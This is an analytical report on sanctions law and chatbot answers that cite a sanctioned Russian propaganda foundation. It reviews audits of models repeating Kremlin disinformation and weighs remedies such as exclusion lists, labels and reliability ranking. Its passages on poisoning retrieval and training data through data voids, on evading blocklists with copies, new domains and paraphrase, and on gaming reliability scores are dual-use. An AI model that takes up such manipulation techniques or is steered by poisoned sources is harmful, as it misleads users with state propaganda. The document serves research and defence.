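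US sanctions law treats information and services differently. In June 2021 the Justice Department seized 33 web domains used by the Iranian Islamic Radio and Television Union, a listed propaganda body, because an American company owned the domains and the union had no licence to use them. Americans who read the union's articles did not break sanctions law, and its channels could continue on Iranian domains.

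### Lamont and the right to receive propaganda

Congress could repeal the statutory exemption, but the First Amendment would still protect people who want to read foreign propaganda as well as people who want to speak. In 1962 Congress told the Post Office to hold certain mail from abroad that officials judged to be "communist political propaganda" and to deliver it only if the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont, a writer and publisher of pamphlets, sued after the Post Office held a copy of the *Peking Review* addressed to him.

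The Supreme Court unanimously struck the law down in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). People could still get the magazine by returning a card, but the Court thought having to ask the government for it would deter them. A schoolteacher without tenure, for example, might not want to be on record as a reader of communist propaganda. The Court based its decision on the addressee's rights, which matters here because the Foundation probably has no First Amendment rights of its own. In 2020 the Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad cannot claim them. An American who asks a chatbot about the Foundation's stories is in much the same position as Lamont, and the government would have to overcome that precedent to defend a law forbidding the chatbot to link to them.

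Some such laws may still be constitutional. In January 2025 the Court upheld an act of Congress that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell it or see it banned in the United States, but the Court relied on the risk that China would collect Americans' data, not on the danger of propaganda. The Court has been more tolerant of labels. In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), it let the government classify three Canadian films as "political propaganda" under a law that required their distributor to disclose their foreign origin. A law requiring a warning beside a citation would therefore have a better chance than one banning the citation, although *Meese* concerned material from a foreign agent, not an independent company's product.

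*Lamont* also does not prevent a company from excluding the Foundation. The First Amendment restricts the government, so a developer can put fondfbr.ru on an exclusion list for American users without violating anyone's right to receive information.

Services to a listed party have less constitutional protection. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving listed terrorist groups training and expert advice, even for peaceful purposes, but stressed that people could still speak freely about the groups independently. Courts are now considering how far that reasoning extends beyond terrorism. *Human rights groups sue over Trump administration's sanctions on ICC* (Tucker, 2026) reports that two groups say US sanctions on the International Criminal Court have illegally impeded their advocacy for Palestinians. Open Society Foundations' *Why We're Suing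 to Defend the International Criminal Court* announces another challenge. Even if these lawsuits succeed, they may not help AI companies much, because the plaintiffs want to do their own advocacy, whereas a developer that gave the Foundation an account would be helping it write propaganda.

### The five cases under US law

The table compares the current EU position with how US law would apply if OFAC listed the Foundation. No US court or agency appears to have applied these rules to a chatbot's answer, so the right-hand column is also an inference.

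| What the developer does | EU: the Foundation under an asset freeze | US: if OFAC listed the Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Pays the Foundation for articles | Forbidden | Probably allowed for finished articles, forbidden for commissioned ones |
| Gives it a chatbot account | Forbidden, a little less certainly if the account is free | Forbidden if paid, probably forbidden if free |
| Links to its site | Unsettled, probably allowed | Almost certainly allowed |
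| Paraphrases it without a link | Very probably allowed | Almost certainly allowed |
| Cites a third site's copy | Unsettled, probably allowed unless the Foundation controls the site | Almost certainly allowed |

The first row is the most surprising, because the EU forbids giving a listed body funds for any purpose, while the Berman Amendment protects imports of information "whether commercial or otherwise". An American developer could therefore probably pay the Foundation for a batch of existing articles, for instance to train a model on them. It could not commission articles, and a subscription to future articles would raise the wire-feed problem. OFAC might object that any such payment goes directly to a blocked party, and few banks would want to risk handling one.

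A chatbot account looks like an ordinary service, and the exemption for finished material does not fit a tool for drafting new articles. The doubt about whether sanctions cover free accounts comes from social media. In 2020 Senator Ted Cruz and others argued that Twitter was breaking the law by giving accounts to Iran's sanctioned leaders, but Twitter kept the accounts. A social network can at least argue that it only carries what its users have already written, but a chatbot helps to write the material, which is close to what OFAC's regulations exclude from the exemption.

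US rules on links differ from the EU's because the amendment also bars restricting information "indirectly". If an American official adopted the European Commission's theory that visibility can be an economic resource, they would be using a rule about money to restrict access to information, which the amendment prevents. The contrast is sharper for RT. The State Department sanctioned RT's parent company, TV-Novosti, in September 2024, but a chatbot can still link American users to rt.com. The same link would probably be illegal in the EU.

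Paraphrase could count as "alteration" of informational materials, which OFAC does not exempt. But that limit applies to work for the sanctioned party, such as rewriting its article before publication. A chatbot that summarises the article for a user is not working for the Foundation, and the summary is plausibly the developer's own protected speech. Copies on other sites raise even less of a sanctions problem. The 50 percent rule would matter only if the developer did business with the site, for example by sharing advertising revenue with it.

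### American developers with European users

The Berman Amendment limits the American president and gives developers no defence against EU law when they serve European users. OpenAI and Google serve most of their European users through Irish subsidiaries, which must follow EU sanctions everywhere. An American developer therefore has to obey both systems. It can do so by following the stricter rule in each case, because US law allows links to sanctioned outlets but does not require them.

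A developer can exclude a source only for European users or for everyone. Google excluded RT by location in 2022. This approach works for a consumer chatbot that searches the web, because the developer can usually estimate where the user is. It works less well through an API, where the developer's direct customer may be a company in Texas with readers in Berlin. It does not work for what the model learned in training, since users everywhere get the same weights.

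Excluding the Foundation worldwide is simpler, but it may cause political trouble in Washington. In August 2025 Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson warned large technology companies, including Google's parent, that censoring Americans to satisfy foreign governments might violate US consumer protection law. A court may well reject that theory, and a developer could avoid the issue by excluding the Foundation as an unreliable source and explaining that choice to its users.

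EU law would not apply to an American developer's sale of an account to the Foundation in Moscow, and for now US asset-blocking sanctions probably would not either. The sale could therefore be lawful under both systems, unless some other restriction on exports to Russia applied.

### The United Kingdom

The UK does not appear to have listed the Foundation either. The UK government's *UK action against Russian foreign information warfare* (2026) describes the main targets of its campaign up to May 2026, including the Social Design Agency and the Centre for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank that it says supported Storm-1516, but does not mention the Foundation. In July the UK added ten affiliates of Rybar, a Russian media company, to the campaign's targets (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *UK action against Russian foreign information warfare*, 2025). A UK listing could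 do more than freeze assets. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Sanctions Notice* (2026) imposes "Internet Services Sanctions" on a cryptocurrency exchange, which require social networks, internet providers and app stores to take reasonable steps to keep a listed party's content, sites or apps from UK users. Chatbots are not among those services, so the measure might not cover a chatbot answer that cites the Foundation.

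## October 2025 to July 2026: the tests that found the Foundation in chatbot answers

On 27 October 2025, about three months after the EU froze the Foundation's assets, ISD reported that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had cited the Foundation as a source. This was a small detail in *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study of Russian sources in general. Maristany de las Casas asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine and counted the answers that cited anything attributable to the Russian state, including government ministries, broadcasters such as RT, and outlets that hide their connection to the state.

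### How the wording of a question changes the sources

The study used three questions on each of five topics: NATO, peace talks, military recruitment, refugees and war crimes. On peace talks, the neutral question asked about the main obstacles to peace, and the biased one asked why Ukraine was refusing to end the war. In the version that ISD calls malicious, the user claimed to be a journalist and asked for details of how Ukraine and NATO were dragging out the war for profit. ISD also translated the questions into Spanish, French, German and Italian. Putting the 15 questions to four chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek) in five languages produced 300 answers. The researchers opened new accounts and, for the four translated languages, connected through servers in the matching countries, so the chatbots probably treated them as users in the EU.

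Nearly 18% of the answers cited a Russian source. Of the 100 answers to each type of question, 11 cited one when the question was neutral, 18 when it was biased and 24 when it was malicious. A user who demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view was about twice as likely to get Russian sources as one who asked openly. The wording affected ChatGPT's answers most and Grok's hardly at all. Gemini cited the fewest Russian sources and sometimes declined to answer biased or malicious questions.

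Language mattered much less. Russian sources appeared in 12 of 60 answers each in Spanish and Italian, and in 9 of 60 each in French and German. The finer breakdowns rest on very few answers; Grok's 40% rate on military recruitment, for instance, is six answers out of 15. ISD also counted sources rather than errors, so an answer that cited RT and explained who runs it would presumably count the same as one that accepted RT's claims.

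Some of these citations come close to what the EU's broadcasting ban probably forbids. DeepSeek cited RT and Sputnik directly. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in German, Italian and Spanish for a list of Ukrainian war crimes, it cited reputable sources but also an English RT article that an Azerbaijani site had reposted. DeepSeek's citation of the Foundation raises a question only under the asset freeze and was probably lawful. DeepSeek also cited VT Foreign Policy, which publishes Lucas Leiroz's columns and, according to ISD, spreads the Foundation's content. ISD asked the European Commission to clarify how sanctions apply when a chatbot cites banned media.

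### Why two tests of the Pravda network disagreed

Only two links in ISD's study led to the Pravda network, the pro-Russian news portals run by the sanctioned company Tigerweb. That was oddly few, because Pravda was by then the best-known example of Russian material in chatbot answers. In March 2025 NewsGuard had reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) broke the story and described the network as aiming to influence chatbots rather than persuade people directly.

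The result was close to that of NewsGuard's first audit, in July 2024. In that audit, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, ten leading models repeated Storm-1516-linked stories 31.75% of the time. The testers posed as people with ordinary reasons to ask, such as a voter or a worried parent. The 2024 audit is the more relevant of the two because the Foundation's members and contributors relay nearly all of Storm-1516's stories.

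In October 2025, four researchers at Manchester and Bern published a study that checked the 33% figure and got 5%. According to flyingpenguin, a blog that later used the study against Demos, Pravda sites appeared in 8% of answers, usually with a warning, and almost only when the question matched a story that nobody outside the network had covered. The researchers concluded that data voids were the cause.

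Much of the gap between 33% and 5% probably comes from the questions and the marking. NewsGuard confirmed to the Swiss newspaper NZZ that it wrote its prompts so that a chatbot only had to agree with the falsehood in the question. The Manchester and Bern researchers also complained that NewsGuard had counted cautious answers as failures and had not published its prompts, which others would need to rerun the test. NewsGuard sells a remedy for the problem it measures, which is a good reason to want the prompts, though it doesn't make the figure wrong. The 5% is also tentative, since it comes from a preliminary audit with a narrow focus.

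The data void explanation is compatible with both numbers. Suppose a chatbot repeats 40% of the false stories that only propagandists have covered, and 1% of all the others. If a tester asks only about stories with no independent coverage, the chatbot fails 40% of the time. If only one question in ten is about such a story, it fails about 5% of the time. The same chatbot can produce either result, so a headline rate means little unless the reader knows how the tester chose the questions.

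### Fifty stories and 3,000 answers

Demos chose stories that almost no reliable outlet would have reported as true. Miller and colleagues took 50 narratives from ten of the Foundation's articles for *GEO for Geopolitics*. They included the stories about soldiers' bodies in meat products and Zelensky's cryptocurrency mining. Miller told Euronews that the claims were "lurid" and did not belong in any mainstream discussion.

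The researchers wrote prompts in English, French and German based on these narratives and gave them to five models. Nilsson-Julien identifies four as Grok 4.20 from xAI, Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, GPT 4.1 Mini from OpenAI and Mistral Small 3.2. The fifth was from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, but she does not give its version. GPT 4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small 3.2 are small models that their developers sell mainly on speed and price, and all three were more than a year old when Demos published, so Miller's description of all five as "frontier" models is generous.

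Demos tested five models on fifty narratives in three languages, which makes 750 combinations. It collected 3,000 answers, or four per combination. The four could be different wordings of a question, repeated runs of the same wording, or a mix of both. Repeated runs capture how much a model's answers to the same question vary, but not how it would respond to another wording. If Demos divided the questions evenly, there were 600 answers per model and 1,000 per language.

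The total of 3,000 answers makes the results look more precise than they are. If all the answers were independent, a result of 16.6% would have a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points either way. But answers about the same story tend to resemble one another. If the story alone decided the outcome, 3,000 answers would give no more information than 50, and the margin would be about 10 points. The real margin is between these two figures, neither of which accounts for how Demos selected the stories.

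### What the three categories contain

Demos's researchers sorted the answers by how they treated the Foundation's material:

- 16.6%, or about 498 answers, served the Foundation's purposes. They actively endorsed its claims, repeated them uncritically, or presented its reporting as a legitimate part of the debate.
- 30.9%, or about 927 answers, dealt with the subject without telling the user that the Foundation was under sanctions or illegitimate.
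- 52%, or about 1,560 answers, rejected or debunked the false claims in some way.

These shares add up to 99.5%. The missing half a percent would be about 15 answers, though it may just be rounding.

The 16.6% covers errors of very different seriousness. One answer might say that the meat story is true, while another might report the allegation, add that Ukraine denies it and leave the user to decide. The second is still a bad answer about something that never happened, but it would leave the user with a doubt instead of a false belief. It would be useful to know how many of the 498 answers were of each kind.

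The 30.9% is harder to interpret because published descriptions of these answers differ. Miller writes that they engaged with the Foundation's claims without flagging the source. Nilsson-Julien writes that they addressed the underlying topic without telling users that the Foundation was a source. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of The Observer's coverage, describes answers that used the Foundation's narratives without mentioning the narratives' origin.

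Adding the 30.9% to the 16.6% and concluding that nearly half of the answers helped the Foundation would be fair only if all 927 answers in the 30.9% used the Foundation's claims. A model asked about the mining story could instead use ordinary news reports to explain that Russian attacks on power stations caused Ukraine's power cuts. That answer would address the topic without mentioning the Foundation, but it would have no reason to mention it. Checking whether Demos counted such answers in the 30.9% requires the answers themselves or a detailed account of the coding rules.

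The categories also do not match the distinctions in sanctions law, since an endorsement may contain no link and a debunking may contain one. The 16.6% therefore measures how often the models gave harmful answers, not how often their developers might have broken the law.

According to Nilsson-Julien, all five models cited the Foundation favourably. But neither she nor Miller breaks the results down by model or language, and the 16.6% average is compatible with large differences. Each model might have given about 100 of the harmful answers, or one might have given 400, failing two thirds of the time, while the other four failed in about 4% of cases. A regulator would respond very differently in the second case, because one company's model would have given most of the harmful answers.

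### Questions that contain the false claim

flyingpenguin accepts Demos's basic result but thinks it is a minor one. On its account, the researchers asked leading questions about invented stories, and the models went along with them about a sixth of the time. The blog adds that Demos's own team wrote all the questions and then presented the answers as a threat to the public.

Wording can affect the results. The chatbots ISD tested cited Russian sources more than twice as often for malicious questions as for neutral ones on the same topic. Demos's four answers per combination might come from differently worded questions, but neither Miller nor Nilsson-Julien reports results by wording, so it is unclear how much of the 16.6% comes from the way Demos asked.

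But the objection is only partly right, because a question about an invented story nearly always has to mention the story. Someone who asks why Ukraine has power cuts is unlikely to get an answer about Zelensky's cryptocurrency mining. People who ask about the mining have already heard of it, perhaps from a video or a friend, and want to know whether it is true. The Clemson researchers who followed Storm-1516 stories from social media into Google searches found evidence that such people exist. For them, a question with a false premise is a realistic test. Asking a model to explain *how* the mining caused the power cuts would be less realistic, since that invites it to skip whether the mining happened.

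flyingpenguin also makes something of a coincidence. In May 2025 NewsGuard tested chatbots on false claims about the Australian election and got 16.6% as well, and the blog suggests that the design of such tests may be at fault. This is weak. The two tests concerned different stories and probably different models, and 16.6% is roughly one in six, which is an easy number to hit by chance.

### Search or memory

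Demos attributes the models' answers to RAG poisoning, which would mean the models retrieved the Foundation's claims through search. As flyingpenguin complains, Demos never checked whether the claims came from the models' training data instead.

Miller's summary contains some evidence that the models used search. He says the Foundation's content was cited through 437 different links, spread over a group of sites that reinforce one another. He apparently means links in the models' answers. A model can write a web address from memory but often gets it wrong, so a large number of working links to specific pages would be hard to explain without search. The number of links doesn't show how many answers relied on them, though, because one answer can contain several links and another none. A model might also recall a story from training and then find a page to support it, in which case the link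 would be real but the page would not be the source of the story.

The memory explanation is also plausible. DFRLab found 37 articles from the Pravda network's English site in the Common Crawl web archive in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab expects this to skew the answers of future models, which is reasonable but not certain, since models do not memorise everything in the archive. The count also covers Pravda, not the Foundation.

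Demos could have separated the two explanations by asking every question twice, once with web search on and once with it off. If the mining story still appeared without search, it must have come from the model's training or from the question. If it appeared only with search on, retrieval would be the likely cause. The test is practical because developers using an API can usually turn search on or off. Comparing the ten articles' dates with each model's training cut-off might also have settled some cases without further testing, since a model cannot have been trained on an article that the Foundation published after that date.

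At least one group, Policy Genome, now runs this kind of comparison. Its *Narrative Monitor* describes 23 audits from September 2026, some with web search and some without. In one without search, Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Plus confirmed in Russian that Romania had annulled the first round of its 2024 presidential election, but denied it in English and Romanian. This error could not have come from a web page the model had just retrieved. When models did search, Russian state or state-linked media appeared in the results saved with 14 of 98 answers in Russian and with none of the 98 matching answers in English. Policy Genome warns that these saved results do not prove that the model read or used the pages.

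The distinction matters because blocking a site affects only retrieval. The 437 links suggest that blocking sources would have affected at least some of the answers Demos collected, but they do not show that it would have prevented most of the 498 harmful ones.

### Whether the Foundation built its pages for chatbots

Demos also examined the Foundation's web pages and concluded that somebody had systematically configured them for machines to read. According to Miller, 98% of the pages it audited permitted AI crawlers to extract unlimited text. The writing was full of statistics, contained few hedges and cited chains of made-up sources, all of which he says models mistake for signs of authority. One of the researchers told Euronews that the Russians had surrounded the documents with hundreds of small technical details to make them visible to AI, and called this information warfare.

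flyingpenguin identifies the permission as a setting called max-snippet, with a value of -1. It is an instruction in a page's code, invisible to readers, that tells search engines how much of the page's text they may show in a preview. A positive number sets a limit in characters, and -1 removes the limit. The setting is older than chatbots with web search, and it does not control which crawlers may visit a page. Site owners normally do that in a separate file.

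According to the blog flyingpenguin, Demos treats max-snippet:-1 as a strong sign of deliberate targeting, although a standard plugin for WordPress, the most widely used software for building websites, adds it automatically. The blog says the same setting appears on Demos's page announcing the report and on the Euronews article about it. The setting is common. It is also on ISD's page for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a study of AI answers about US elections, and in the code of *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers* (Underhill, 2026), a trade article that warns about the practice Demos describes.

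A feature is evidence of intent only if it is much more common among people who have that intent than among people who don't. If nearly every page built with a popular plugin permits unlimited previews, the setting's presence on 98% of the Foundation's pages shows little more than that the Foundation uses the plugin. Demos would need to compare those pages with the pages of ordinary charities and small news sites. If only 30% of the comparison pages allowed unlimited previews, the 98% would start to suggest intent, but wanting search traffic would explain it just as well as a plan to reach chatbots would.

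In a March 2026 memo, the Washington think tank FDD (2026) explained that news outlets in the United States and other democracies usually charge for access or block AI crawlers, while the state media of Russia, China, Qatar and Turkey are free to read. Propagandists want as many readers as possible, so they have little reason to restrict access. Chatbots will therefore find their pages more easily than a newspaper's, even if nobody published them with chatbots in mind.

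The writing style is only slightly better evidence. An organisation that pretends to investigate human rights abuses needs its reports to look documented, with figures, witnesses and sources, to convince human readers too. Demos may be right that models are especially easy to fool in this way, but that would not explain why the Foundation adopted the style.

Other sources, including the leaked Social Design Agency papers, offer better evidence of Russian intent than Demos's audit. The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* describes leaked documents with a plan to shape what AI systems will later "know" about the origins of the war and NATO's role. It would not be surprising if the Foundation shared that aim, but the audit does little to show that it does.

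Demos does not appear to have replied publicly to these criticisms. Miller's summary of 7 September presents the 98% figure without mentioning how common the setting is. flyingpenguin also objects that Will Perrin funded the report. Perrin helped design the duty of care behind the UK's Online Safety Act, and flyingpenguin says the report argues for extending platform regulation to language models. This is a reason to examine Demos's recommendations closely, but it does not change what the models answered.

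### How often ordinary users meet the Foundation

Later tests suggest that newer and larger models have not solved the problem Demos found. GDI, an organisation that assesses the risk of disinformation on news sites, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics with little or no mainstream coverage. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that each model repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-directed or Kremlin-aligned sites in about 90 of 128 answers (70% for Claude and 71% for Mistral). The rates are high partly because GDI chose these topics deliberately and counted contested claims as well as false ones. Even so, the results make it difficult to dismiss Demos's finding as a problem of small, outdated models.

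Language can also make a big difference, and Demos tested only in English, French and German. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study from NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga, analysed 18,263 answers about the Latvian parliamentary election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews. Sources owned or influenced by hostile states appeared in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The rate did not rise before the vote, which Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues take as a sign that the differences came mainly from how the systems retrieve pages. The Foundation also publishes in Russian, so Demos's figure may not apply to people who ask about it in that language.

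The tests are hard to compare because each counted something different:

| Test | Subject of the questions | What the researchers counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, July 2024 | Storm-1516 stories | Repeating the story | 31.75% |
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | The Pravda network's false claims | Repeating the claim | 33% |
| Manchester and Bern, October 2025 | The Pravda network's claims | Repeating a claim; citing a Pravda site | 5%; 8% |
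| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | The war in Ukraine | Citing a Russian state source | 18% |
| Miller and colleagues, July 2026 | The Foundation's stories | Endorsing a story, repeating it or treating it as legitimate | 16.6% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Topics with little mainstream coverage | Repeating contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites | 70% and 71% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, November 2026 | The Latvian election | Citing a hostile-state source | 4.0% to 34.6%, depending on language |

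Most of the variation in the table could come from the choice of questions, so it doesn't show that chatbots improved between March 2025 and July 2026, or that they became much worse by October. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that popular chatbots mostly debunked the Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods that NPR and NewsGuard tried on them in August 2026.

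Demos's result for the five models is still worth taking seriously. Demos asked them about 50 stories that the Foundation had published and judged about 498 of their answers useful to the Foundation. All five models cited it favourably at least once. A well-designed product should do better on claims this outlandish, and a developer can't excuse the failures by saying that few people ask about them.

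The scale of the harm still depends on how many people ask about the Foundation's stories. The chance that an ordinary answer spreads one of them is the share of all questions that concern such a story, multiplied by the share of those questions that the chatbot gets wrong. Demos estimated only the second number. If one question in 100,000 concerned one of these stories, and chatbots failed on 16.6% of those, users would get a harmful answer about once in every 600,000 questions. The one in 100,000 is a made-up figure, and the real share could be far higher just after a story spreads on social media, or far lower in an ordinary week.

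ISD's neutral questions are a little closer to everyday use, but ISD wrote those too, and DeepSeek is the only chatbot it mentions as citing the Foundation. To measure exposure, researchers would need a sample of real conversations that records which pages the chatbot retrieved and which links users opened. Developers could draw such a sample from their logs without publishing anyone's questions, but none of the five developers appears to have done so for the Foundation.

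## July and August 2026: what Demos recommended and whether excluding sources works

Demos published its test results with recommendations by Miller and colleagues for government, AI companies and civil society. The recommendations were meant to strengthen Britain's "epistemic security", disrupt hostile information operations, and keep AI from becoming a new channel for foreign interference. Miller defines epistemic security as defending the supply of information that AI systems depend on. He writes that fact-checkers can miss manipulation of that supply because they check an answer's content rather than the sources the system retrieved.

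According to flyingpenguin, the report calls for platform regulation for language models and for "black-lists", presumably of sites that models should not retrieve. Someone could reasonably support either without the other, because a list specifies which sources a company should avoid, while regulation could make the company responsible for the result and let it choose the method.

Demos's findings support lists less than one might expect. The models found the Foundation's content through 437 different links, which makes a short list less useful. The 30.9% of answers that gave no warning about the Foundation are a better argument for labels, although some of those answers may not have used its material.

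Miller has also written D-RAIL, a strategy for disrupting influence operations. It targets an operation's infrastructure, funding and personnel instead of the content it publishes (*Information Warfare*, Miller, 2026). Its users work out how the operation reaches its audience, try to disrupt that process, and measure whether they succeeded. Miller argues for leaving content alone because action against one illicit operation affects fewer bystanders than action against a type of speech. Under this approach, a developer would exclude the Foundation's own sites but still let its chatbot discuss Zelensky and cryptocurrency.

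### The August paper

In February 2025, well before it tested the Foundation's stories, Demos (2025) called for clearer responsibility within government, new and renewed regulation, media policy that supports domestic information, and better protection for elections and candidates. It later tested chatbots on elections and found factual errors in 34.1% of the answers, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services*. The errors included a wrong election date and an invented candidate. Chatbots can make such mistakes without any Russian involvement, so a remedy aimed only at hostile sources would not fix them.

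On 20 August 2026, Demos published *Epistemic Security*, a broader plan by Hannah Perry, Azzurra Moores and Flynn Devine. Perry and Devine had also worked on the July report. *Epistemic Security* calls for the next government to act across departments to secure the country's information supply chains, confront "unaccountable corporate power and foreign dependencies", revive trusted and local news, and update regulation.

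This goes further than the 2025 paper, which offered first steps for the government. Demos now says the situation demands more than incremental action. The language about corporate power and foreign dependence was also absent from the 2025 paper's main headings. It applies rather well to chatbots, since none of the five companies whose models Demos tested in July is British.

The emphasis on news also differs from the July report's focus on hostile operations. Perry's *New UK Prime Minister should elevate Defending Democracy Taskforce to tackle bots* makes a similar case for a more resilient supply of information. More local reporting would give chatbots better pages to retrieve on many subjects. It would help less with the Foundation's stories, because a newspaper has no reason to write about an invented meat scandal until the false story is already spreading. Fact-checks would help with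 those stories, but they would need to appear quickly.

### Where a developer can intervene

A chatbot's developer can deal with a bad source at several points between the user's question and the finished answer. AI Forensics' *Governing AI Search* maps these points, though it says the map is not exhaustive. The table compares the main options, including how each handles the usual ways around a block.

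| Remedy | Where it acts | A copy on another site | A new domain | A paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion list | Before the model reads the search results | Gets through unless the list includes that site | Gets through until someone adds it | Gets through |
| Label | When the model reads a page, or when the user sees the link | Usually loses the label | Has no label until someone adds it | Usually loses the label |
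| Reliability ranking | When the system orders and selects pages | Takes the copying site's score | Starts with a default score | Takes the score of the site that publishes it |
| Shared threat data | Before the search, by updating lists, labels and scores | Often detectable | Detectable if the operator reuses servers or code | Hard to detect automatically |

Exclusion is the simplest of these. The system can set a search engine not to return certain domains, or it can drop them from the results before any text reaches the model. Either way, a program compares web addresses without assessing whether a story is true. This makes exclusion cheap to run and fairly predictable, and a company can explain it in one sentence.

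A filter that compares addresses misses copies at addresses it doesn't list. A filter containing only fondfbr.ru, the one address in the EU's listing, would miss the Foundation's articles on CopyCop's sites. A developer could add all 293 known CopyCop sites, but a new domain costs very little. Some copies are also on sites nobody wants to block. If someone saves one of the Foundation's articles in a public web archive, the copy has the archive's address, and excluding the archive would remove millions of harmless pages.

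Columns that reword the Foundation's claims are harder still to exclude. A developer could exclude VT Foreign Policy because Lucas Leiroz cites the Foundation there, but that would also remove the site's other writers. The developer would then be judging a publication's general quality, a much bigger decision than following a sanctions list.

### What happened when GDI tried an exclusion list

The most direct evidence on excluding sources came in October 2026, when GDI published a brief on Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. GDI wanted to know whether an automated test could detect state-backed stories in chatbot answers, and whether a regularly updated exclusion list might reduce them.

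GDI built its questions from known data voids on subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote. One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine's Dnipropetrovsk region. According to GDI, it had not, so there was no mainstream report of it. Mistral answered that Russia had taken the village as of August 2026 and named the Russian Ministry of Defence as its source without a caveat.

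Claude also repeated the ministry's claim, but it added that every report it had found came from Russian state media citing the ministry, and that it could not find independent confirmation. That is quite a good answer to the question. GDI's main figure, the share of answers that repeated a contested or false claim, is high for both models partly because it includes answers that repeat a claim in order to question it. The finer results separate the two models much more clearly:

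| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Answers about contested or false claims | 128 | 128 |
| Repeated the claim | 70% (about 90) | 71% (about 91) |
| Presented it as true, as a share of the repeats | 28% (about 25) | 48% (about 44) |
| Flagged or contradicted it, as a share of the repeats | 60% (about 54) | 20% (about 18) |

The rest of the repeats, about 11 from Claude and 29 from Mistral, presumably attributed the claim to someone without commenting on it. If so, Claude repeated a claim without any warning in about 28% of its 128 answers, and Mistral did so in about 57%. Both rates are bad, but a regulator who saw only the 70% and 71% figures would wrongly conclude that the two models were equally risky.

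The answers were also unstable. GDI asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times, and the answers fell into four different categories. One said there was no evidence Russia had taken the village, and another presented its capture as settled fact. A company that tests a question once and gets a good answer therefore learns very little about what the next user will see. If GDI repeated every question eight times, the 128 answers came from only 16 questions, and a few unusual subjects could have changed the results a lot.

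Claude read more pages per answer than Mistral, including more from high-risk Russian and sanctioned sites, but it based its answers on fewer state-linked sites. It read TASS, another Russian state outlet, and RT or Sputnik, while GDI never saw Mistral read any of them. The model that read more Russian state media also handled it better, which suggests that keeping bad pages away from a model is not the whole solution.

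GDI then gave Claude an exclusion list of 191 sites and compared 34 answers with 34 matching ones produced without the list. Listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 of the 34 answers produced without the list, and for one of the 34 produced with it.

The list did not noticeably change what Claude concluded. In one condition, 10 of the 34 answers agreed with the false or contested claim, and in the other, 13 did. GDI correctly says that this is too few answers to show a difference. A test of this size could reliably detect a drop in agreement only if it were as large as from roughly a third of the answers to roughly a tenth. The list might have a moderate benefit that GDI missed, or no benefit.

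Claude's answers could still repeat the claim after a filter removed the sites. Other pages may have carried the same story, Claude may have learned it in training, or it may have accepted what the question implied. To tell these explanations apart, GDI would need to check where the claim came from in each answer that still agreed with it, and run many more questions. Until somebody does that, developers can promise that an exclusion list will keep a site out of their search results, but not that it will make the answers more accurate.

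### Labels and what the model needs to know

A developer can leave a sanctioned page in the results and label it, either beside the link or in the text given to the model. A label beside the link helps only users who look at the link. Giving the label to the model is more useful because it can change the answer. For example, a model given a label identifying the Foundation as a Russian influence organisation can give less weight to its supposed months-long investigation.

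Claude warned users about the Volnoye story without any label that GDI mentions, but that was a fairly easy case because the Russian Ministry of Defence's allegiance is well known. The Foundation is a harder case, and Miller told Nilsson-Julien that the AI had mistaken it for a legitimate human rights organisation. Labels are probably most useful for organisations like this, whose names are misleading.

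However, users may not always see a label. When another site copies an article, the copy usually lacks the original's label, and when a chatbot paraphrases an article without linking to it, the interface has no link to label. The label can also be lost when the chatbot uses the original page. GDI found that Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations. Users could not have identified the sources by checking the links, and the researchers had to work them out from the text of the answers.

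Labelling a source probably makes little difference under EU sanctions, because an asset freeze applies no matter how honestly anyone describes the source. The broadcasting ban's exception for journalists might help a news organisation's chatbot, but relying on it would be risky for a general-purpose one.

### Ranking by reliability

The system can rank sources instead of deciding whether to exclude each one. It gives each source a reliability score and combines that with a score for how relevant the page is to the question. Suppose it multiplies the two. For a question about Ukraine's power cuts and Zelensky's supposed cryptocurrency mining, the Foundation's article might score 0.9 for relevance and 0.1 for reliability, giving 0.09. A newspaper article about Russian attacks on power stations might score 0.2 for relevance and 0.9 for reliability, giving 0.18, so it would rank first even though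 it never mentions cryptocurrency.

Ranking can also fail in this invented example. If the best newspaper article is about something else and scores only 0.05 for relevance, its total is 0.045 and the Foundation's page ranks first again. Ranking only orders the pages the search finds, so it is weakest in data voids, where the Foundation's stories do best. A developer can prevent this by setting a minimum reliability score, but that removes low-scoring sites from the results altogether, as a blocklist would, only less visibly.

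People can also manipulate the scores. The operators behind Storm-1516 have taken over lapsed domains with respectable histories, and leaked papers describe a Russian contractor building a Wikipedia imitation. Companies openly sell similar services for commercial purposes. The Cipher Brief describes one Chinese provider that told state media it had more than 200 clients and guaranteed a top-three placement on any AI platform. The guarantee may be salesmanship, but a scoring system that relied on a site's age or professional appearance would reward whoever worked hardest to imitate a reliable source.

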